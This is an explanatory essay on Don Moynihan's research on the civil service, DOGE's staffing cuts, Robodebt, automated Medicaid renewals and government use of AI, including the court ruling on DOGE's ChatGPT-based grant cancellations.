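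Moynihan relies on a study of the late 19th-century US Post Office by the economists Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu for historical evidence. Mail arrived more reliably and with fewer errors after civil service reform, mainly because lower turnover gave postal workers time to build up experience. This is good evidence that stability builds skill, but sorting mail is very different from advising on policy, and Schedule F covers policy jobs. Lewis's work on programme managers is more relevant. The theory also gives little guidance on how much protection is enough, and rules that protect experts can also protect idle staff.

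Moynihan thinks intimidation makes all of this worse. Vought, who returned to OMB in 2025, had said he wanted bureaucrats "to be traumatically affected", and Elon Musk posted the identities of employees whose jobs he considered fake. Officials who expect such treatment have little reason to tell an appointee that he is wrong.

### The case against DOGE

Moynihan criticized DOGE in two 2025 essays for *The Atlantic*, *The DOGE Project Will Backfire* and *DOGE Is Making the IRS a Tip Jar for Public Services*. The earlier essay, published in February, dealt with the loss of state capacity. According to the Ford School's *DOGE's greatest threats to government productivity and civil service workers* (2025), he predicted that the project would "likely slow down the government", which needs staff to collect revenue, care for veterans, track the weather and keep food and workplaces safe.

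Much of the argument was about the employees who would remain. Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, his original partner in the project, had written that they would welcome resignations prompted by an order to return to the office. The government cannot choose who leaves under such a policy, and people with good offers elsewhere presumably find it easiest to go. Moynihan added that public employees are motivated partly by the sense of being in a team with an important goal. Senior staff who see their recruits lose their jobs may conclude that their own work does not matter either.

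In *This Tax Season, an IRS in Crisis*, a newsletter post from the same spring, Moynihan puts the return on each dollar spent on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, at between $5 and $12. DOGE's early firings concentrated on probationary employees, who were new to their posts and easier to dismiss. At the IRS, many of them were experienced accountants and tax lawyers recruited to audit the rich, and the unit that pursued tax evasion by billionaires lost 38 per cent of its staff. Moynihan predicts that the IRS cuts will be DOGE's largest financial effect and will cost the government far more than they save.

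He cited an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that the loss could reach $2.4 trillion over ten years. The think tank CBPP explains that this figure assumes the IRS loses half its staff, and that an 18 per cent cut would cost $1.6 trillion. Most of either sum depends on how many taxpayers start cheating once they expect fewer audits, which is hard to forecast. The Budget Lab put the loss of revenue from the audits alone at almost $160 billion.

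His most detailed study of DOGE is about the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which Musk announced he was closing on 3 February 2025. Within days almost all of its staff were on forced leave, and by the end of the month the administration had cancelled 90 per cent of its contracts and grants. In *The Death of USAID*, Moynihan and Zuppke (2025) argue that the closure can be understood only in light of how Trump governs. Online conspiracy theories had falsely accused the agency of crimes, and a movement already suspicious of the state believed them. In a newsletter summary of the same title, Moynihan predicts that human misery "on a massive scale" will be DOGE's most consequential legacy.

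### The case for presidential control

Supporters of Schedule F argue that voters choose a president to run the executive branch, and that their vote changes less than it should if he cannot remove the officials who shape policy. Americans for Prosperity makes this argument and adds that some employees are ineffective or even hostile to a new administration's priorities. DOGE's aims may have gone beyond saving money. The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, described DOGE's first weeks as an attempt to exert control over a sprawling government, agency by agency.

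Moynihan concedes that civil servants are harder to fire than private employees and, as a group, more liberal than the public. But he replies that, on the evidence, they broadly try to follow elected officials of either party, and that they also answer to Congress, which writes the laws they carry out. The democratic argument seems strongest for a small number of senior policy advisers. It is a much weaker justification for firing a tax auditor because she was still on probation, and firing people on those grounds removes poor performers only by luck.

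Some conservatives who share DOGE's aims agree. The Washington Examiner's *What DOGE’s failure says about Trump’s second term* defends the goals of cutting waste and regulation, but describes an "arrogant and indiscriminate glee" in how Musk's team fired people and cancelled contracts. The administration has a better claim to democratic backing on foreign aid. Critics had called USAID wasteful for decades, and, as Anthropology News recounts, Congress later approved the administration's request to take back unspent development money. But the agency had already stopped working by then.

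### What had happened by late 2026

Trump and Musk had promised that DOGE would cut $2 trillion. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, put the official total at $9 billion, less than half of one per cent of that. The figure covers only what Congress formally took back, so it leaves out salaries and many cancelled contracts. *DOCE Beats DOGE* (2026), from Harvard's Ash Center, adds that federal costs rose by $190 billion in the first four months of 2025. The rise is weaker evidence about DOGE than it seems, because benefits and interest payments make up most of the budget. Still, the evidence supports Moynihan's remark in spring 2025 that DOGE was finding it harder than expected to cut spending.

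DOGE was far more successful at reducing staff. Firings and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000, according to The Jackpot's *How DOGE’s Modernization Mission May Have Inadvertently Undermined Federal AI Adoption*, a repost of a Brookings article. When a large group left in September 2025, Moynihan told Reuters the loss of experienced people would be hard to reverse.

His warning about the IRS was partly too gloomy. The Fiscal Times' *A Diminished IRS May Be Costing the US Billions* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 28,000 workers through 2025. The IRS told Fortune (2026) that it expected to end 2026 with 74,000 employees, about the same as a year earlier. Together these figures imply a cut of a little over a quarter, rather than the half that DOGE had promised and the $2.4 trillion estimate assumed. The agency also called its 2026 filing season a historic success,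 though processing ordinary returns was never the main worry.

The lost revenue will take longer to measure, because audits come well after people file. The Budget Lab expects the layoffs to save $45 billion over ten years, so the cuts will cost the government money overall if weaker enforcement loses it more than that. Even the narrow estimate of $160 billion is well above that amount, although it too is a forecast. The Fiscal Times cites reporting that taxpayers and designers of tax shelters have become bolder, as Moynihan predicted. Douglas O'Donnell, the acting commissioner who left in early 2025 after refusing to share tax data, told Fortune that the effects would more likely appear years later.

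Evidence on other services varies in quality. *The DOGE Time Bombs*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, blames the cuts for worse air travel, fewer weather balloon launches and a slow response to the 2025 floods in Texas, where call centres collapsed and rescue teams arrived days late. Moynihan had warned about these kinds of failure. But flights ran late and disaster agencies made mistakes before DOGE too, and it is hard to say how much of each failure the missing staff would have prevented.

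There is less doubt about what DOGE did at USAID. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reports that nearly all of the agency's 16,000 employees lost their jobs, as did an estimated 280,000 contractors, partners and local staff. It also reports that deaths from disease have spiked in Uganda. Devpolicy's *Into the Wood Chipper* cites a study in *The Lancet* that projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The true number will depend partly on whether other governments replace the money, but Moynihan's prediction would hold even if the projection were several times too high.

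### Recent work

In 2025 Moynihan also published a journal article on the "unitary executive", the legal theory that the president personally controls everything in the executive branch. In April 2026 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, one of 223 awarded from nearly 5,000 applications. The Ford School's *Moynihan receives prestigious Guggenheim fellowship* (2026) describes his project as a study of how the Trump administration's management of public services affects both their delivery and democratic accountability. He said such an award was rare for research on the inner workings of government. That June he was a visiting fellow at LMU Munich, where he joined a research group on the future of bureaucracy, according to CAS LMU's *Prof. Don Moynihan, Ph.D*.

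## Automation and AI in government

Moynihan's research on government technology is mostly about automation, in which a computer applies fixed rules to information the government already holds. None of the journal articles from 2022 to 2025 on his CV has AI in its title, but they include a paper on Ukraine's digital resilience in wartime and a study of Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme. A study of automated Medicaid renewals is due to follow. He also leads a $1.15 million evaluation, funded by the Walmart Foundation, of digital tools that might help people get benefits.

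In his work with Herd, Moynihan favoured having agencies look up facts in records instead of making applicants prove them. But governments can use the same kind of records to demand money back from people, as Australia's did on a very large scale.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual income figures. Under Robodebt, the government compared the tax figures with what people had reported while on benefits. Where the two did not match, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and assume the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

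Suppose a casual worker is unemployed for half the year and claims benefits, then stops claiming when she gets 13 fortnights of warehouse shifts at A$1,600 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to all of the A$7,150 she receives.

Her income for the year is A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight. If she had earned A$800 in each fortnight on benefits, every payment should have been A$350 lower. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$4,550 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

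Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. But people usually claim unemployment benefit because their income has changed, so the method was unreliable for the people whose debts the government was trying to calculate.

The recipient then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. If her employer had closed or she had thrown the payslips away, she might be unable to. Robodebt therefore imposed all three costs that Moynihan and Herd had described. The recipient had to work out where the figure came from, track down the evidence and cope with an accusation that she had taken public money.

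In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected roughly A$751 million of this before it agreed to pay the money back.

Moynihan and four co-authors published their study of the scheme, *Digital Administrative Burdens and Clawback Logics*, in 2025. A clawback is the recovery of money already paid. Most research on administrative burden deals with people trying to get into a programme or stay in it, but Robodebt also affected people who had left years before and had no reason to keep their records. The scheme did not need AI, since its central calculation was a division by 26.

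### Automated Medicaid renewals

The Medicaid study is about automation with the opposite purpose. During the pandemic, states had kept people on Medicaid without the usual checks, and in 2023 they had to resume renewing millions of cases. In an automated renewal, the state checks wage records and other data it can already get, and if these show that someone still qualifies, it renews her insurance without sending her a form.

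Herd, Moynihan and three co-authors studied the help that states received from the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House. *Health Affairs* accepted their paper, *Increasing Automated Medicaid Renewals during the Unwinding*. "Unwinding" is the usual name for the return to normal checks. Automated renewals reduce work for both caseworkers and the people they serve, so they appeal even to an agency that cares mainly about its own costs.

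But the software in 29 states and Washington, DC, checked whether households were eligible when it should have checked each person, according to *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, a Communications of the ACM opinion article by researchers and data scientists. About 500,000 people, most of them children, wrongly lost their insurance.

The difference matters because Medicaid's income limits are generally higher for children than for adults. Suppose a mother gets a pay rise that puts her over the adult limit, while her son still qualifies. The system should renew the boy's insurance and ask for more information only about her. If it treats the household as a single case, he can lose his insurance because she did not return a form that his renewal did not require.

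Federal officials intervened, and the loss of coverage was temporary. The Australian government, by contrast, continued to average incomes until late 2019, several years after the scheme began. A programming error can affect every similar case in a state before anyone notices, while a caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong.

### Who can read the code

The Communications of the ACM article attributes the slow discovery of such errors partly to agencies having nobody who can read their software. In one state, workers suspected that a recent change had introduced mistakes, but they had only anecdotes as evidence, which the contractor dismissed. The agency relied on reports that the contractor had not updated in years. Outside researchers eventually found a widespread pattern of odd results that only a bug could explain.

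Another state had hired a marketing firm to advertise its social services online. The name of one year-long campaign suggested that it used one method of bidding for advertising space. After months of analysis, the researchers learned that it had used a different method, and that only one person at the firm had known this. The agency also tried to build its own system to handle the data, but its staff lacked the training to check it, and some records were off by a factor of 1,000.

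These stories support the article's main argument, that a government that outsources more of its technology needs more technologists of its own. An agency can rarely describe in advance everything it will want from a system, so contracts leave things out. When a new need comes up, somebody has to judge whether the contractor's price is reasonable and whether the finished work does what the law requires. Marketing experts and caseworkers can't be expected to do this.

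The evidence comes from a few projects that the article's contributors worked on themselves, and they are more likely to have been called in where things were going wrong. It does not show how often agencies with good technologists avoid the same mistakes. But the examples are specific enough to show what an in-house expert would have done, such as querying the data or asking the contractor to document its work.

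In May 2026 Eddy Conroy, who works for a network of college-access organisations, described the new federal student aid application form in a guest post for Moynihan's *Can We Still Govern?*. Students now answer 38 questions, down from more than 100, and the Education Department gets more of their tax information directly from the IRS. The share of high school seniors who had completed the form by 1 May was 11.7 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

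Part of that rise is probably a recovery, because the form came out late and full of faults in 2023 and late again in 2024. Conroy blames old technology, contractors' mistakes, too little money from Congress and too little attention from the Biden administration. The department put Jeremy Singer, the president of the College Board, in charge, and he worked with career staff to fix the form. Conroy credits the Trump administration with keeping the team together.

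Moynihan himself has objected to the loss of such people elsewhere in government. In a short introduction to another guest post, Vinton's *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, he wrote in mid-2026 that technologists had played a growing role in federal agencies until DOGE "purged them from public service". He also complained that DOGE had formally ended on 4 July without a final report. DOGE had taken over the US Digital Service, and the administration had closed 18F, a team that built software for agencies and taught them how to manage contractors.

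Merici Vinton, who helped design the IRS's free tax-filing service, raises the subject of AI herself, as the introduction is about staff and does not mention it. She wants a strong central digital department to set standards for how agencies use AI, and thinks governments without a clear position on it will waste time debating tools instead of outcomes. She also wants a shared system for verifying income that any state could use. This might save SNAP applicants from having to track down payslips, provided the system records when people earned their money as well as how much.

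### How DOGE used AI

Journalists and a federal court have each documented one of DOGE's uses of AI in unusual detail. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a tool DOGE had used to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. One engineer, the head of a startup, had written the code. He had no experience in medicine or government purchasing, and he used outdated, inexpensive models that valued some contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million.

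Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes of that kind. But a contract usually includes its value and often leaves out the consequences of cancelling it. To know whether a hospital can do without a contractor, somebody has to find out who else could do the work and what would happen to patients in the meantime.

The other case began at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds museums, documentaries and humanities research. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) describes how two young DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

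DOGE used ChatGPT's answers as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. The chatbot flagged a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights.

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the grant cancellations in a 143-page opinion. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that she found them unconstitutional and ruled that DOGE officials had no authority to order them. As Ascher explains, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing ideas it disliked. It had also denied people equal protection by cancelling grants because they mentioned a particular race or sex.

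The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the test that each grant had to pass, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

McMahon's ruling does not forbid agencies to use chatbots. Even if ChatGPT had sorted every grant exactly as DOGE wanted, the cancellations would not have stood, because the government would still have been withdrawing money over the ideas in the grants. Using the chatbot did make the case easier to prove. Ascher points out that courts rarely see such direct evidence of discrimination, since officials don't usually write down a forbidden reason next to each decision.

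Ascher, a lawyer who writes about how agencies use AI, thinks they could still use language models to review research or look for weaknesses in a draft rule, but only for work that an accountable official can properly check. That limit could rule out some of the most time-saving uses, because checking an answer may take as long as producing it.

### AI beyond DOGE

In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that critics should blame the people who ran DOGE, not the technology. They say AI could translate government services for people who don't speak English and do a first review of the documents in disability claims. Those claims take so long that, by their figure, about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting. They want agencies to disclose each use in detail, as Canada requires, and independent inspectors to enforce ethical rules.

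Sanders and Schneier's argument fits the humanities grants well, since DOGE asked ChatGPT an improper question and got the kind of answers it wanted. It is less helpful with the Medicaid error, which unintentionally took insurance away from half a million people and had nothing to do with anyone's political aims. An administration with better intentions could make the same mistake if it had no one to check the software. Their examples are also proposals, so they show what AI might do for the public more than what it has done.

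DOGE may even have made AI harder for the government to adopt. A January 2026 commentary from the think tank Brookings gives several reasons. The Biden administration had recently hired AI specialists, many of whom were still on probation when the mass firings began. Because DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs, employees who might have welcomed it had reason to fear it and quietly obstruct new projects. DOGE's search for sensitive personal data may also have made agencies more reluctant to share records, even for good purposes.

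Federal use of AI has nevertheless grown quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The total excludes DOGE's own AI projects. Agencies report their own uses, and clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage. These figures make it hard to argue that DOGE halted adoption, but they don't refute the claim about DOGE, because adoption could have grown faster without it.

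The government labels 445 of these uses "high-impact", a category that covers AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision. The Biden administration's test was broader and also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision. For example, an official might consider an AI system's score for a benefit claim along with other evidence. Biden's test could cover that system, but the newer one might not, even though the score could still change the result for the claimant.

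Agencies are supposed to explain how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how people can appeal. They left out some of the required information about risk management for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use.

Contractors were involved in developing 72 per cent of the deployed systems for which agencies identified the developer. Brookings also found that the government had advertised 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, compared with 318 listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024 alone. The administration has set up a US Tech Force to bring in technologists for two years at a time. These technologists may help, but career officials who dislike a project can wait for them to leave.
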